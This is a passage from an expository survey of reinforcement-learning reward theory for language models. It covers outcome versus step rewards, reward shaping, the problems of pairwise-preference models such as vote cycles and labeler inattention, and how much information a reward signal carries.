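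The fitted rewards can be too high early in an attempt and too low later, with the errors cancelling in the old data. Jia and colleagues use the Markov property to show that such errors also cancel under a new policy. Many different beginnings lead to the same state, and many different continuations follow it, in all combinations. If the error varied from one beginning to another, the errors in the totals would vary too, and the fit would be visibly bad. The fit can therefore be 5 points too high on everything before a state only if it is 5 too low on everything after it. Any policy that passes through the state picks up both errors, so they still cancel.

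Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out the exact price. They let each step earn between 0 and 1, so totals run from 0 to $H$. Up to logarithmic factors, $H^4 C_{\text{step}}/\varepsilon^2$ attempts are enough, and there are tasks with $C_{\text{step}} \le 2$ on which no algorithm can manage with fewer than order $H^4/\varepsilon^2$. For step rewards they cite a lower bound of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so the difference is one factor of $H$. For a task of 100 steps this means about 100 times as many attempts, if the constants are similar. (On the 0-to-1 scale, their bound becomes $H^2/\varepsilon^2$, though it then assumes that no single step contributes more than $1/H$.)

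This compares the worst cases for the two kinds of reward, which may be different tasks. Ren and Xie's hard case is a chain of two-way choices like the button machine, except that the right button pays only slightly more on average. The learner sees either 0 or $H$ instead of the total, drawn at random so that the average equals the total. With noisy 0-or-1 rewards at each step, this chain would need only about $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, so the gap on this task is two factors of $H$. One of those factors comes from the extreme label, since a coin flip between 0 and $H$ has a variance of up to $H^2/4$, while the sum of $H$ separate 0-or-1 rewards has a variance of at most $H/4$. The number of extra attempts an outcome reward requires therefore depends on how noisy it is, as well as on how rarely it comes.

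### Collecting data by trial and error

A system in training usually collects its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies this case using *coverability*, $C_{\text{cov}}$, the step coverage that the best possible dataset would give against every policy the learner might consider. With total returns between 0 and 1, the paper's algorithm needs on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}H^3/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, times a term for the complexity of the functions it can choose from. This is within about a factor of $H$ of the number needed by a comparable algorithm that receives step rewards. Both this paper and Ren and Xie's extend their bounds to comparisons between attempts.

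The algorithm is optimistic. In each round, it favors combinations of a reward model and a value function that fit the data and predict a high return, then tries the matching policy. Chen and colleagues show why choosing the two together matters with a two-step example in which only the second action, A or B, affects the reward. The true reward is 0.20 for the first step, then 0.20 for A or 0.19 for B. A rival reward model assigns 0 to the first step, then 0.38 to A or 0.39 to B. Both models predict a total of 0.39 for B. A learner that has only tried B and settles on the rival model will rate A as worse and never try it, however long it trains. The joint method tries A because the true model also fits the data and predicts a total of 0.40 for A. A policy that kept some randomness would eventually try A as well, so this problem mainly affects learners that commit fully to one fitted model.

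Chen and colleagues also found a two-step problem in which outcome rewards are exponentially worse than step rewards. The learner has to find a hidden direction $v$ among many candidate directions in $d$ dimensions. It guesses a direction $a$ at the first step, and the second step merely pays out a second reward. The dot product $a \cdot v$ measures how close the guess is, and the average rewards are

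$$r_1 = \tfrac13\big[1 + a\cdot v + \max(0,\; a\cdot v - b)\big], \qquad r_2 = \tfrac13\big[1 - a\cdot v\big].$$

A learner that sees $r_2$ on its own is playing a game of hot and cold, since every guess reveals how close it was. Existing methods then find a good answer in about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts. But in the sum, the closeness terms cancel:

$$r_1 + r_2 = \tfrac23 + \tfrac13\max(0,\; a\cdot v - b).$$

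The candidates are far enough apart that no wrong guess exceeds the threshold $b$. With the values used in the proof, every wrong guess has an average outcome of 2/3 and the right one has 7/9. The learner can only try the candidates one by one, and their number grows exponentially with $d$. For $d = 100$, there can be more than 600 million.

The example is consistent with the upper bound because each guess leads to its own state, making $C_{\text{cov}}$ as large as the number of candidates. Step rewards overcome the poor coverage by revealing a simple pattern that is lost in the sum. The cancellation is exact by design, and in a less carefully built task some of the hint would probably remain in the total. The example still refutes the claim that outcome rewards are always nearly as good as step rewards.

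### When every step has to be right

Suppose the button machine gives a reward of 1 if all 20 presses are right and 0 otherwise. A random attempt succeeds about once in a million, and a failure rules out only one sequence. Even a learner that never repeats a sequence needs about half a million tries on average. With a mark for each step, one attempt is enough to learn the sequence, because a wrong mark on one button shows that the other is right. Even if 10% of the marks were mistaken, a majority vote over 15 attempts would get all 20 steps right more than 99.9% of the time.

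Ren and Xie proved the general form of this result. For $n$ random attempts, any learner's average shortfall on the worst sequence is at least

$$\tfrac14\left(1 - \frac{n}{2^{H-1}}\right).$$

With 20 steps and 262,144 attempts, this is still 1/8, where the best possible return is 1. Getting below 1/8 takes on the order of $2^H$ attempts, although $C_{\text{step}}$ is only 2. The effect of step 7 shows up in a sum whatever happens at the other steps, but it shows up in the all-or-nothing score only when the other 19 presses are right, which happens once in 524,288 random attempts.

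For outcomes between these extremes, Ren and Xie define a coefficient that is large when very different step rewards would produce nearly the same outcomes. If this coefficient and a related one for planning are small, and the way the outcome combines the steps meets some further conditions, the number of attempts needed again grows only polynomially with $H$.

The exponential number of attempts needed depends on how bad the starting policy is. If it gets each step right 70% of the time instead of 50%, all 20 steps are right about once in 1,250 attempts. At 80% this rises to about once in 87, and at 90% to about once in 8. Outcome rewards are then usable, even though the task and the reward haven't changed.

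A designer could avoid the problem by rewarding the number of right steps, but that changes the goal. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, gives the example of a 100-step process with 99% accuracy per step. On average 99 steps are right, but all 100 are right only 37% of the time. A process that is perfect in half of its attempts and makes four mistakes in the other half averages 98 right steps, so it earns less reward, but it succeeds 50% of the time.

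### Signals that fade

Emadi also points out that later steps can obscure the effects of early ones, which leaves little information about the early steps in the outcome. If each later stage preserves at most a fraction $\eta$ of the information about an earlier one, a signal of strength $\Delta^2$ shrinks to at most $\Delta^2\eta^k$ after $k$ stages. Once $n\Delta^2\eta^k$ falls below about 1, $n$ outcomes are too few to tell whether the early stage went well. In Emadi's example of a semiconductor factory, $\eta = 0.85$, $\Delta^2 = 0.2$ and $n = 10{,}000$ wafers, which puts the limit at about 47 stages. Testing ten times as many wafers raises the limit by only about 14 stages.

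If the outcomes of attempts from the same starting point have a correlation of $\rho$, any number of those attempts is equivalent to at most $1/\rho$ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the limit is 10. Adding a check partway through an attempt helps more, because the decay restarts at that point.

These bounds apply to judging a step, which is a different task from raising the success rate. If later stages remove nearly all of the difference between a good and a bad early step, that step has little effect on how often the current policy succeeds. A learner that ignores the step loses little for now, though the step may matter more once the later stages improve.

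### Denser rewards with the same best policy

Since step rewards can save so many attempts, a designer may want to add some to a sparse outcome reward without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the bonus from the soccer example, $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, can do this. They call $\Phi$ a *potential function*, and it rates how promising each state is. Over a whole attempt, the intermediate terms cancel:

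$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^H\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If $\Phi$ is zero in every final state, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which is the same for every policy that starts from $s_0$. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that this is true even if the potential is wrong. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that any other bonus on transitions between states, unless it only rescales the reward, can make a worse policy score highest in some environment.

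The requirement that the potential be zero in final states is easy to overlook. Suppose the button machine's state records the earlier presses, $\gamma$ is 1, and $\Phi$ is the share of the 20 steps that the agent has got right. Each right press then earns 0.05 immediately. An attempt with 19 right presses accumulates 0.95, and setting the final potential to zero subtracts all of it at the end. Otherwise the attempt would keep the 0.95, and the agent would partly be learning to maximize the number of right steps.

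Because the bonuses cancel, they don't help an algorithm that uses only total rewards. With $\gamma = 1$, shaping adds the same constant to the total for every attempt at a prompt, and GRPO removes that constant when it subtracts the group average. Shaping benefits algorithms that learn from a step's reward before later steps cancel it. One example is Q-learning, which estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner of this type makes the same updates whether it receives the bonuses or starts with estimates based on the potential.

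How much it helps depends on how good the guess is. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the relation

$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

If $\Phi(s)$ equals the return that the best policy would get from $s$, then the best action has a shaped value of 0, every worse action has a negative value, and the learner only has to look one step ahead. But a designer who knows this function has already solved most of the problem. On the all-or-nothing button machine, a useful potential has to differ between correct and incorrect partial sequences of presses, so it has to contain the same information that step rewards would provide.

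Ng and colleagues build potentials from simpler ingredients, such as the distance to a goal or the number of subgoals reached. These can mislead the agent in a maze, for example, where straight-line distance to the exit draws it into dead ends near the exit. It then has to unlearn this habit. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that learning speed depends on how the designer defines the potential, even though the best policy doesn't. The theorem guarantees that the potential won't change what unlimited training would find, but a bad potential can still use up limited training time.

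A potential can also come from outcome scores. Starting from a given state, run some policy $\mu$ to the end many times and record its average return, $V^\mu(s)$. Using $V^\mu$ as the potential (with $\gamma = 1$) makes the average shaped reward for a step equal to the change in expected return that the step causes, which is the advantage of that single step. Jia and colleagues proved that the advantages of any policy $\mu$, used as step rewards, lead to the same best policy as the original outcome. Rewarding each step with the expected return itself can fail. Suppose going left leads to a 90% chance of success whatever happens next, while going right leads to another choice, between certain success and certain failure. If $\mu$ chooses at random, the expected returns are:

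| Route | Return expected after each step | Sum | Sum of advantages | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then either action | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Right, then the correct action | 0.5, 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Summing the expected returns counts the left route's early promise twice, which leads to the wrong choice of route. Summing the advantages avoids this because they measure only changes in expected return.

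This method requires restarting from intermediate states. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) notes that robots generally can't do that, whereas a language model can continue from any piece of text. Restarting also doesn't help much if success is extremely rare. Random continuations from the first step of the all-or-nothing button machine almost never succeed, so nearly all the estimated advantages would be zero.

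### Which assumptions hold for a pretrained language model

Text generation meets some of the assumptions behind the favorable results. When the model uses no outside tools, each token leads to a known state. The model can restart from any point, and after pretraining it does much better than random on most steps.

But Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the two kinds of coverage largely disappears, because the state includes all the text so far and so the last step identifies the whole attempt. Their theorem still applies, but its constant may be exponentially large. For a similar reason, Emadi says that Jia and colleagues' result does not cover the deep processes in *The Critical Horizon*, including long chains of reasoning.

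For pass-or-fail tasks, we can see how large the constant is from the probability $p$ that the base model passes. A policy that gives only the base model's passing answers, in their original proportions, gives each one with $1/p$ times the base model's probability, so the coverage ratio is $1/p$. The ratio is about 8 at a pass rate of 12%, and a million at a pass rate of one in a million. Whether an outcome reward is practical therefore depends heavily on how often the base model passes, and much less on how many tokens it writes.

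Language models don't fit the all-or-nothing case exactly either. A model can correct a mistake in its reasoning before the final answer, so a wrong step needn't ruin the attempt. Formal proofs come closer to the button machine because the checker rejects any invalid step, but on most steps the model starts out much more likely to be right than wrong.

The upper bounds also assume that the algorithm searches over all candidate value and reward functions, and that these candidates include the true functions or close approximations. GRPO does no such search, and nobody can verify the second condition for a large neural network. If $H$ counts tokens, a single factor of $H$ multiplies the number of attempts by 10,000 for a 10,000-token answer, so a polynomial bound can still be useless as a forecast. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap seen in practice between outcome and process rewards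 probably comes from weak algorithms, not from a shortage of information. That inference is reasonable where coverage is good, but their theorem gives it little support on problems that the base model almost never solves.

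## Proofs and data on what comparisons between answers reveal

To turn comparisons into a reward, a developer needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the formula behind InstructGPT's reward model, known as the *Bradley–Terry model*. For answers A and B to a prompt $x$, it can also be written as

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B \mid x)}{P(B \succ A \mid x)} = r(x,A) - r(x,B).$$

The left side is the *log-odds* of the choice. If A wins two thirds of the votes, the odds are 2 to 1 and the difference is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

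### What the missing constant costs

Comparisons between answers depend only on differences in reward, so no number of them can reveal a constant added to the reward of every answer to a prompt. This constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

A learner that only has to choose among answers loses nothing. The best answer is still the best, GRPO subtracts the group average anyway, and under a KL penalty the constant multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor. One popular method depends on this. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference training, explain how direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the formula for the best KL-penalized policy into

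$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would take a sum over all possible answers. But $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in every comparison. DPO can therefore fit the policy directly to the comparisons without a reward model.

The learner can't tell from comparisons whether any answer is good. If both answers to a question about drug doses are dangerous, labelers will pick the less dangerous one, and the scores may look the same as those for two excellent answers. A developer also can't use a fixed cutoff to find prompts a model handles badly, because scores for different prompts have different zero points. Including a refusal among the answers helps, since its score shows how high an answer must score to be better than no answer.

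The same gap can occur within a prompt. If labelers compare answer A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs, the scores in each pair are known only up to a separate constant. A reward model can partly fill this gap by generalizing from similar answers. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) use a measure called *connectivity* to describe how well the data determine the scores relative to one another. Connectivity is high if any two reward functions that disagree about the test answers also disagree about the pairs that labelers compared.

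They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on general instruction-following. The two datasets that emphasize safety had low connectivity to the test set and led to 74% and 75% accuracy. A third had much higher connectivity and led to 78%, although its reward model separated answers by smaller margins. Training data from the same source as the test set led to the highest accuracy, 82%. The pattern fits the theory, but four datasets that differ in many ways are modest evidence, and the test labels came from another reward model.

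### When comparisons are nearly as good as scores

If a single reward function generates all the choices, comparisons can replace scores without requiring many more attempts. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, proved this by building an interface between labelers and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The interface stores one attempt $\tau_0$ by a random policy, along with all the reward functions that still fit the answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new attempt $\tau$, the interface checks whether those functions give roughly the same value for $r(\tau) - r(\tau_0)$. If they do, it returns that value without consulting labelers. Otherwise, labelers compare $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ many times, and the interface converts the share of wins into a reward difference and discards the functions that no longer fit.

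The algorithm needs as many attempts as it would with true rewards, provided that it tolerates small errors in them. The number of comparisons is at most of order

$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 g^2},$$

where $d$ measures the complexity of the possible reward functions, $g$ is the error that the algorithm tolerates, and $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the curve that converts reward differences into choice probabilities. The number doesn't grow with the number of attempts, so labelers can stop once the reward is clear, even if training goes on.

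The slope can be very small. Labelers pick the better attempt 99.3% of the time when the reward difference is 5, and 99.8% of the time when it is 6. Telling those rates apart takes more than a thousand comparisons. Raising the largest possible difference from 2 to 5 multiplies the bound by about 250. So many comparisons are needed partly because everything is compared with one random attempt, which a good attempt will nearly always beat. Comparing attempts of similar quality should take fewer comparisons.

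The recent bounds for outcome rewards also extend to comparisons. Chen and colleagues compare each new attempt with one from a fixed reference policy. Their method favors reward models that predict high returns, but comparisons don't determine the constant added to every return, so a model could predict any return. They therefore subtract the predicted return of the reference policy. The number of comparisons needed is then of order $C_{\text{cov}}H^3/\varepsilon^2$, the same as with scores. Ren and Xie, who work with a fixed dataset, fit to comparisons instead of recorded totals, and their bound keeps its leading term of $H^4 C_{\text{step}}/\varepsilon^2$.

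Both papers treat the preference model as fixed and put its effect into constants. Wang and colleagues calculate that, under Bradley–Terry, the smallest slope shrinks exponentially as the range of possible returns grows. If returns grow with the length of the task, these constants could matter more than the powers of $H$.

All three results assume that a single reward generates the choices through a known formula. Wang and colleagues proved that when the formula is unknown, the best policy can be impossible to determine, even if there are only two candidate formulas.

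### Why a perfect labeler can reveal less

Suppose an agent can play safe and get 0, or take a risk with equal chances of losing 1 and winning $w$. The risk is worth taking only if $w$ is more than 1. Labelers who compare the outcomes without error prefer winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, whether $w$ is 0.9 or 1.1, so their choices can't show whether to take the risk. If they choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, they prefer the win to the safe outcome 71% of the time for $w = 0.9$ and 75% of the time for $w = 1.1$. About a thousand comparisons would then be enough to tell the two cases apart.

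This example is scaled down from one in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022). If labelers never make mistakes, their choices reveal how they rank the outcomes but not how much better one outcome is than another. The learner can infer the size of these differences from how often labelers make mistakes, but only if labelers make fewer mistakes when the difference is larger.

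The order of the answers is enough for a language model that only has to find the best answer to each prompt. How much better one answer is than another matters when an action has an uncertain result, such as a command that might delete a file, or when an ambiguous prompt leaves it unclear what the user wants. It also matters under a KL penalty, because training then balances reward against how far the model moves from the reference model.

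Knox and colleagues found two more failures in the standard approach to robot and game clips, which assumes that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. First, when clips all have the same length, comparisons can't reveal whether a constant has been added to every step's reward, because it changes both totals in a pair equally. The constant matters in tasks that can end early. An agent that gets −1 per step until it reaches a goal will hurry there, but adding 2 to every step's reward makes it avoid the goal for as long as it can, because each step now earns +1. Second, single-step clips contain no information about how much to discount later rewards. Language-model training usually treats a whole answer as one step, which avoids the first problem for single answers. The second could matter in a conversation where one answer affects later turns.

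Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge a clip by its *regret*, the total amount by which its actions fall short of the best available ones. A car speeding toward a wall hasn't lost any reward yet, while a car that escapes a crash with a scrape has, but most people would probably prefer the second clip. In the gamble, a labeler who judges by regret rates the win and the loss equally. Both rate above playing safe if $w = 1.1$ and below it if $w = 0.9$, so the labeler's choices reveal the best action even if the labeler makes no mistakes. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons of this kind always identify a reward with the right best policies. In a simulated delivery task, regret also predicted crowd workers' choices better than summed rewards did. However, labelers have to recognize the best decision, which is more difficult in harder tasks.

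### Votes that no reward fits

Suppose three equally large groups of labelers rank three answers as ABC, BCA and CAB. The first and third groups prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. Each vote is two to one. A reward that fits would need

$$r(A) - r(B) = r(B) - r(C) = r(C) - r(A) = \log 2,$$

but the three differences add up to 0 for any reward, and here they would have to add up to $3\log 2$. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a tie in every vote.

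Each person in this example is consistent, and the cycle comes from adding up their votes, as the Marquis de Condorcet noted in the eighteenth century. Xing (2026) states the general test in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*: when comparisons link all the answers, a scalar reward fits the choice probabilities if and only if the log-odds around every cycle add up to zero.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the same votes to show that a more detailed reward model runs into more cycles. If a reward model can't tell A from C, it has to give them the same score and misses a real preference. If it can tell all three apart, the votes it has to fit form a full cycle. Dong and colleagues split the prediction error into a part due to missing detail and a part due to cycles, and in their experiments the total was often lowest at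 a medium level of detail. But a more detailed model could always give the same scores as a less detailed one, so the best achievable fit shouldn't get worse. The rise in total error at high detail probably has more to do with how the models were fitted.

### One score for people who disagree

Even without cycles, pooled votes can fail to reflect how much people care. Suppose A is worth 3 more than B to 60% of labelers, and B is worth 30 more than A to the other 40%. On average, B is better by $0.4 \times 30 - 0.6 \times 3 = 10.2$. But if everyone votes without mistakes, A wins 60% of the votes and gets the higher score.

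With Bradley–Terry noise, A still wins with 57% of the votes, because the first group picks A 95% of the time and the second almost never does. If A were worth only 1 more than B to the first group, they would pick it 73% of the time, and B would win with 56%. Mistakes thus preserve some information about intensity, but in this example they make B win only if the majority picks A less than five times in six.

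With more than two answers, the score also depends on which other answers are in the data. Suppose labelers have these rankings:

| Share of labelers | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | A | B | C |
| 12% | A | C | B |
| 40% | B | C | A |

Answer A beats answers B and C with 60% of the votes each, and B beats C with 88%. In the best Bradley–Terry fit, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its comparisons, equals its actual average win rate. If labelers see every pair equally often, the answer with the highest average win rate therefore gets the highest score. The averages are 60% for A, 64% for B and 26% for C, so B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to each alternative. Without C in the data, A would get the highest score.

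Ranking options by average win rate is a voting rule called the *Borda count*. Dong and colleagues credit a 2024 paper by Siththaranjan and others with linking this rule to preference training. B is a defensible winner, since 40% of labelers put A last and only 12% put B last. But under this rule, adding a weak answer can change the order of two better ones. Few developers deliberately choose a voting rule when they fit a reward model, let alone one with this property.

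According to Pukdee and colleagues, the fit generally finds the reward whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones, measured by KL divergence and averaged over the pairs in the data. In a synthetic test with choices that no reward fits, the scores came close to this best reward after 131,072 comparisons, but the predicted probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points for choices that a reward does fit. More data improve the estimate of the best-fitting reward but can't remove the error in that reward's own predictions.

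Some reward always fits the comparisons if the winning and losing answers come independently from two separate sources. A developer can arrange this by having a strong model write the winners and a weak one write the losers. The reward for an answer is then the log of the ratio between its probability under the strong model and its probability under the weak one. This reward indicates which model probably wrote the answer, and it reflects quality only as far as the two models differ in quality.

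### Differences that labelers miss

Labelers may also fail to notice what makes one answer better. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice are

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that the labeler would see after careful thought, $\beta$ is how much attention the comparison gets, and $\eta$ is a bias, such as a liking for whichever answer comes first. (This $\beta$ is not the strength of a KL penalty.) A vote near 50–50 can mean that two answers are equally good, or that one contains a serious error that hardly anyone notices.

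In one of Xing's examples, every labeler would, after careful thought, give A a reward of 2, B 1 and C 0. The flaw in C is obvious next to B, so that comparison has $\beta = 2$. A's advantages are subtle, so $\beta$ is 0.4 against B and 0.2 against C. The log-odds are then 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2 for B over C, so the first answer in each pair gets 60%, 60% and 88% of the votes, respectively.

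These are the same votes as in the table, and the fit again puts B first. B may be a reasonable compromise if labelers disagree, but it is a mistake if they just aren't paying enough attention, since everyone would prefer A on reflection. More votes of the same kind can't show which is the case. Xing proved that any set of rewards can account for any set of choice probabilities, given suitable biases and levels of attention.

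Passing the cycle test doesn't rule out such errors. If labelers overrate every confident answer by the same amount, a scalar reward can fit their votes perfectly and still reward confidence. Labels also become much less useful when labelers pay little attention. When $\beta$ is small, cutting attention to one tenth means that about 100 times as many labels are needed to find out which answer is better.

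Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. The data comprised 15,001 votes on 32 models, after removing ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes. The cyclic part, which no set of scores can reproduce, made up 4.2% of the squared log-odds. Noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time ($p = 0.008$). The excess was largest for coding questions, which may take more attention to judge, but Xing points out that pooling votes across people and prompts can also create cycles.

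This dataset contains cycles, but a single score per model accounts for almost all of the pattern. That is reassuring for leaderboards but less so for reward models, which score individual answers, because averaging each model's results over many prompts could easily hide cycles among answers to a single prompt. A small cyclic part is also not evidence that the scores measure what people would want after careful thought.

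### Possible remedies

Rankings of three or more answers can reveal disagreement that separate pairwise comparisons can't. Suppose half of the labelers rank the answers ABC and the other half CBA. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if half ranked them BAC and the other half CAB. A full ranking from each labeler would distinguish the two cases, because everyone's second choice is B in the first and A in the second. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof by Qin and others that pairs alone can't identify a mixture of labeler types and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. Records of who made each comparison could serve the same purpose, since someone who compares all three pairs has effectively ranked the answers.

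InstructGPT's labelers did give such rankings, but the reward model learned one score from the resulting pairs, which discards this information. Rankings may also save labor, since Wang and colleagues proved that ranking $K$ answers at once can reduce the number of queries by a factor of about $K$. They suspect the real benefit is smaller, because their model treats the pairs in a ranking as independent judgments.

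Another remedy is to drop the reward and treat training as a game between two policies, which a policy wins when people prefer its answer. The solution is a *von Neumann winner*, a policy that wins at least half the time on average against any other policy. One always exists, even when the votes are cyclic. For the three equal groups, it gives each answer one third of the time. As with the coin flip, no fixed reward for single answers can make that mix the only best policy. Wang and colleagues showed that some existing algorithms can find such a policy when run against copies of themselves.

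With votes of 60%, 60% and 88%, the game always selects A, which is the right choice if labelers were inattentive. But it also selects A when 60% slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B, as long as A wins the vote. Because the game follows majorities, it solves the problem of cycles but doesn't recover how strongly people hold their preferences.

In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) consider the game too pessimistic, because each policy prepares for the worst possible opponent. They suggest repeatedly replacing the current answer with one that people tend to prefer to it. They prove that this process, the game and ordinary reward training all lead to the same policy when scores explain the votes and all three methods use a KL penalty. When the cyclic part is small, the first round of either the process or the game is close to reward training,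 and the second round adds nearly all of the correction for cycles. Switching methods would therefore change little if cycles among answers are as weak as those among models in Chatbot Arena.

Developers can also model the labelers. Some versions of DPO assume several types of labeler and estimate a separate reward for each. This can show that a minority strongly prefers B, if the data can separate the types and both groups make mistakes at the same rate for the same difference in reward. If one group makes more mistakes, its preferences will look weaker than they are. Xing suggests also recording response times, which may help distinguish a close call from a difference that a labeler missed. Even with perfect estimates, someone has to decide how much weight each group gets.

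The last option is to learn several rewards at once. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let labelers say that two attempts are equally good, or that they are *incomparable* because each is better in a different way, as when one car drives faster but less safely than another. Training on forced choices treats such conflicts as near-ties, but this method uses them to learn a separate reward for each objective.

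This model is harder to fit. The label "incomparable" should be likely when either car is much faster and the other much safer, but less likely than "equal" in between, where the cars match on both counts. Drago and colleagues proved that no model with these properties has a convex loss, so training can get stuck in a solution that isn't the best one. This matters less for neural networks, because their losses aren't convex in the network's parameters under Bradley–Terry either. The developer also has to decide in advance how many objectives there are. Since there is no longer a single best policy, training aims for a set of policies that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another, and someone has to choose among them.

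## Estimates of how much information a reward carries

A pass-or-fail test or a comparison between two answers has only two possible results, so it provides at most one bit of information on average, whatever the task or the algorithm. Reinforcement learning works for training language models even though this low limit can make it look hopelessly inefficient. Experiments that allow only tiny changes to a model help to explain why it works.

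### The ceiling on a pass-or-fail mark

An event of probability $q$ carries $-\log_2 q$ bits of information, so surprising events carry more. A coin landing heads carries 1 bit, and a one-in-a-thousand event carries about 10. If an attempt has pass rate $p$, a pass carries $-\log_2 p$ bits and a failure carries $-\log_2(1-p)$. The average is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

When $p$ is small, a pass would be very informative but hardly ever happens, and a failure is no surprise. A learner that sees the right answer instead gets $-\log_2 p$ bits every time, if there is only one right answer:

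| Pass rate | Bits from a pass-or-fail mark | Bits from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.081 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 6.6 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00018 | 16.6 |

At a pass rate of 1 in 100,000, seeing the right answer once gives about as much information as 92,000 pass/fail marks. When the pass rate is above 50%, a mark gives more information than seeing the right answer. If many answers are right, a worked example carries extra bits, but these only show which right answer the teacher chose.

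$H(p)$ is an upper bound, and a learner may get much less information than that. If a judge assigns marks by flipping a fair coin, each mark has one bit of entropy but carries no information about quality. The pass rate $p$ must also be calculated separately for each problem. A model that always solves half of its problems and never solves the rest has an average pass rate of 50%, but it can learn nothing from its marks.

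Other forms of reward can carry more information. A rating from 1 to 7 carries at most $\log_2 7 \approx 2.8$ bits. A full ranking of nine answers, which InstructGPT's labelers sometimes gave, carries at most $\log_2(9!) \approx 18.5$ bits. That is about half a bit for each of the 36 pairs of answers, because the order of many pairs follows from the order of others. A pass-or-fail mark on every step carries at most one bit per step.

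The low limit on how much information a mark can carry at low pass rates matters most for an untrained model. If such a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and must continue "The sky is", supervised training shows it "blue" and immediately makes that word more likely. With only right-or-wrong marks, the model needs about 100,000 random guesses on average to produce "blue" once. In pretraining, each tenfold increase in the pass rate tends to take a similar amount of computing, so most of it is spent at pass rates where a mark carries almost no information. Updates are also erratic at these pass rates, because most groups of attempts contain no success and a rare success gets a very large advantage.

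This is a good reason to begin with pretraining and to pick problems that the model sometimes solves. It is a much weaker objection to reinforcement learning on a model that already has a fair chance of solving the problems. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero started at 15.6% on AIME 2024, and a pass/fail reward on a problem with that pass rate can carry up to 0.62 bits.

### Bits per token

The longer an attempt is, the less information a single reward carries per token. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, assumes that a reasoning model writes more than 10,000 tokens per attempt. If the only reward is a pass-or-fail mark at the end, the model receives less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. In pretraining, the model is given the correct token after every prediction. Ord estimates that this provides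 up to 16 bits per token at the start and about 3 bits per token for most of the process. The 3-bit figure is about 30,000 times what the pass-or-fail mark provides. Tasks for AI agents can take a million tokens, which increases the gap to a factor of millions.

The figure of 3 bits is rough. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman, puts the usual prediction loss at around 1 bit per token. Some of that loss is also unlearnable, since a model can't learn how to finish "Bob's favorite color is" if the color doesn't appear earlier in the text. But the gap is so large that these corrections hardly matter.

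Ord warns that his figures are upper limits and that some bits are more useful than others. The exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is of little use, while a test result is nearly always relevant to the task. A reward given as a 32-bit number would raise the limit to 32 bits, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. His best guess is that the shortage of information limits the breadth of what models learn, so reinforcement learning would produce deep skills in the areas developers train on but fewer unplanned abilities elsewhere than pretraining did.

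### One number and a gradient with billions of entries

The gradient for a model with 8 billion parameters is a list of 8 billion numbers, which seems hard to square with a limit of one bit. Thinking Machines Lab resolves the puzzle by splitting the update for one attempt $\tau$ into two factors:

$$G = A \cdot S, \qquad S = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau).$$

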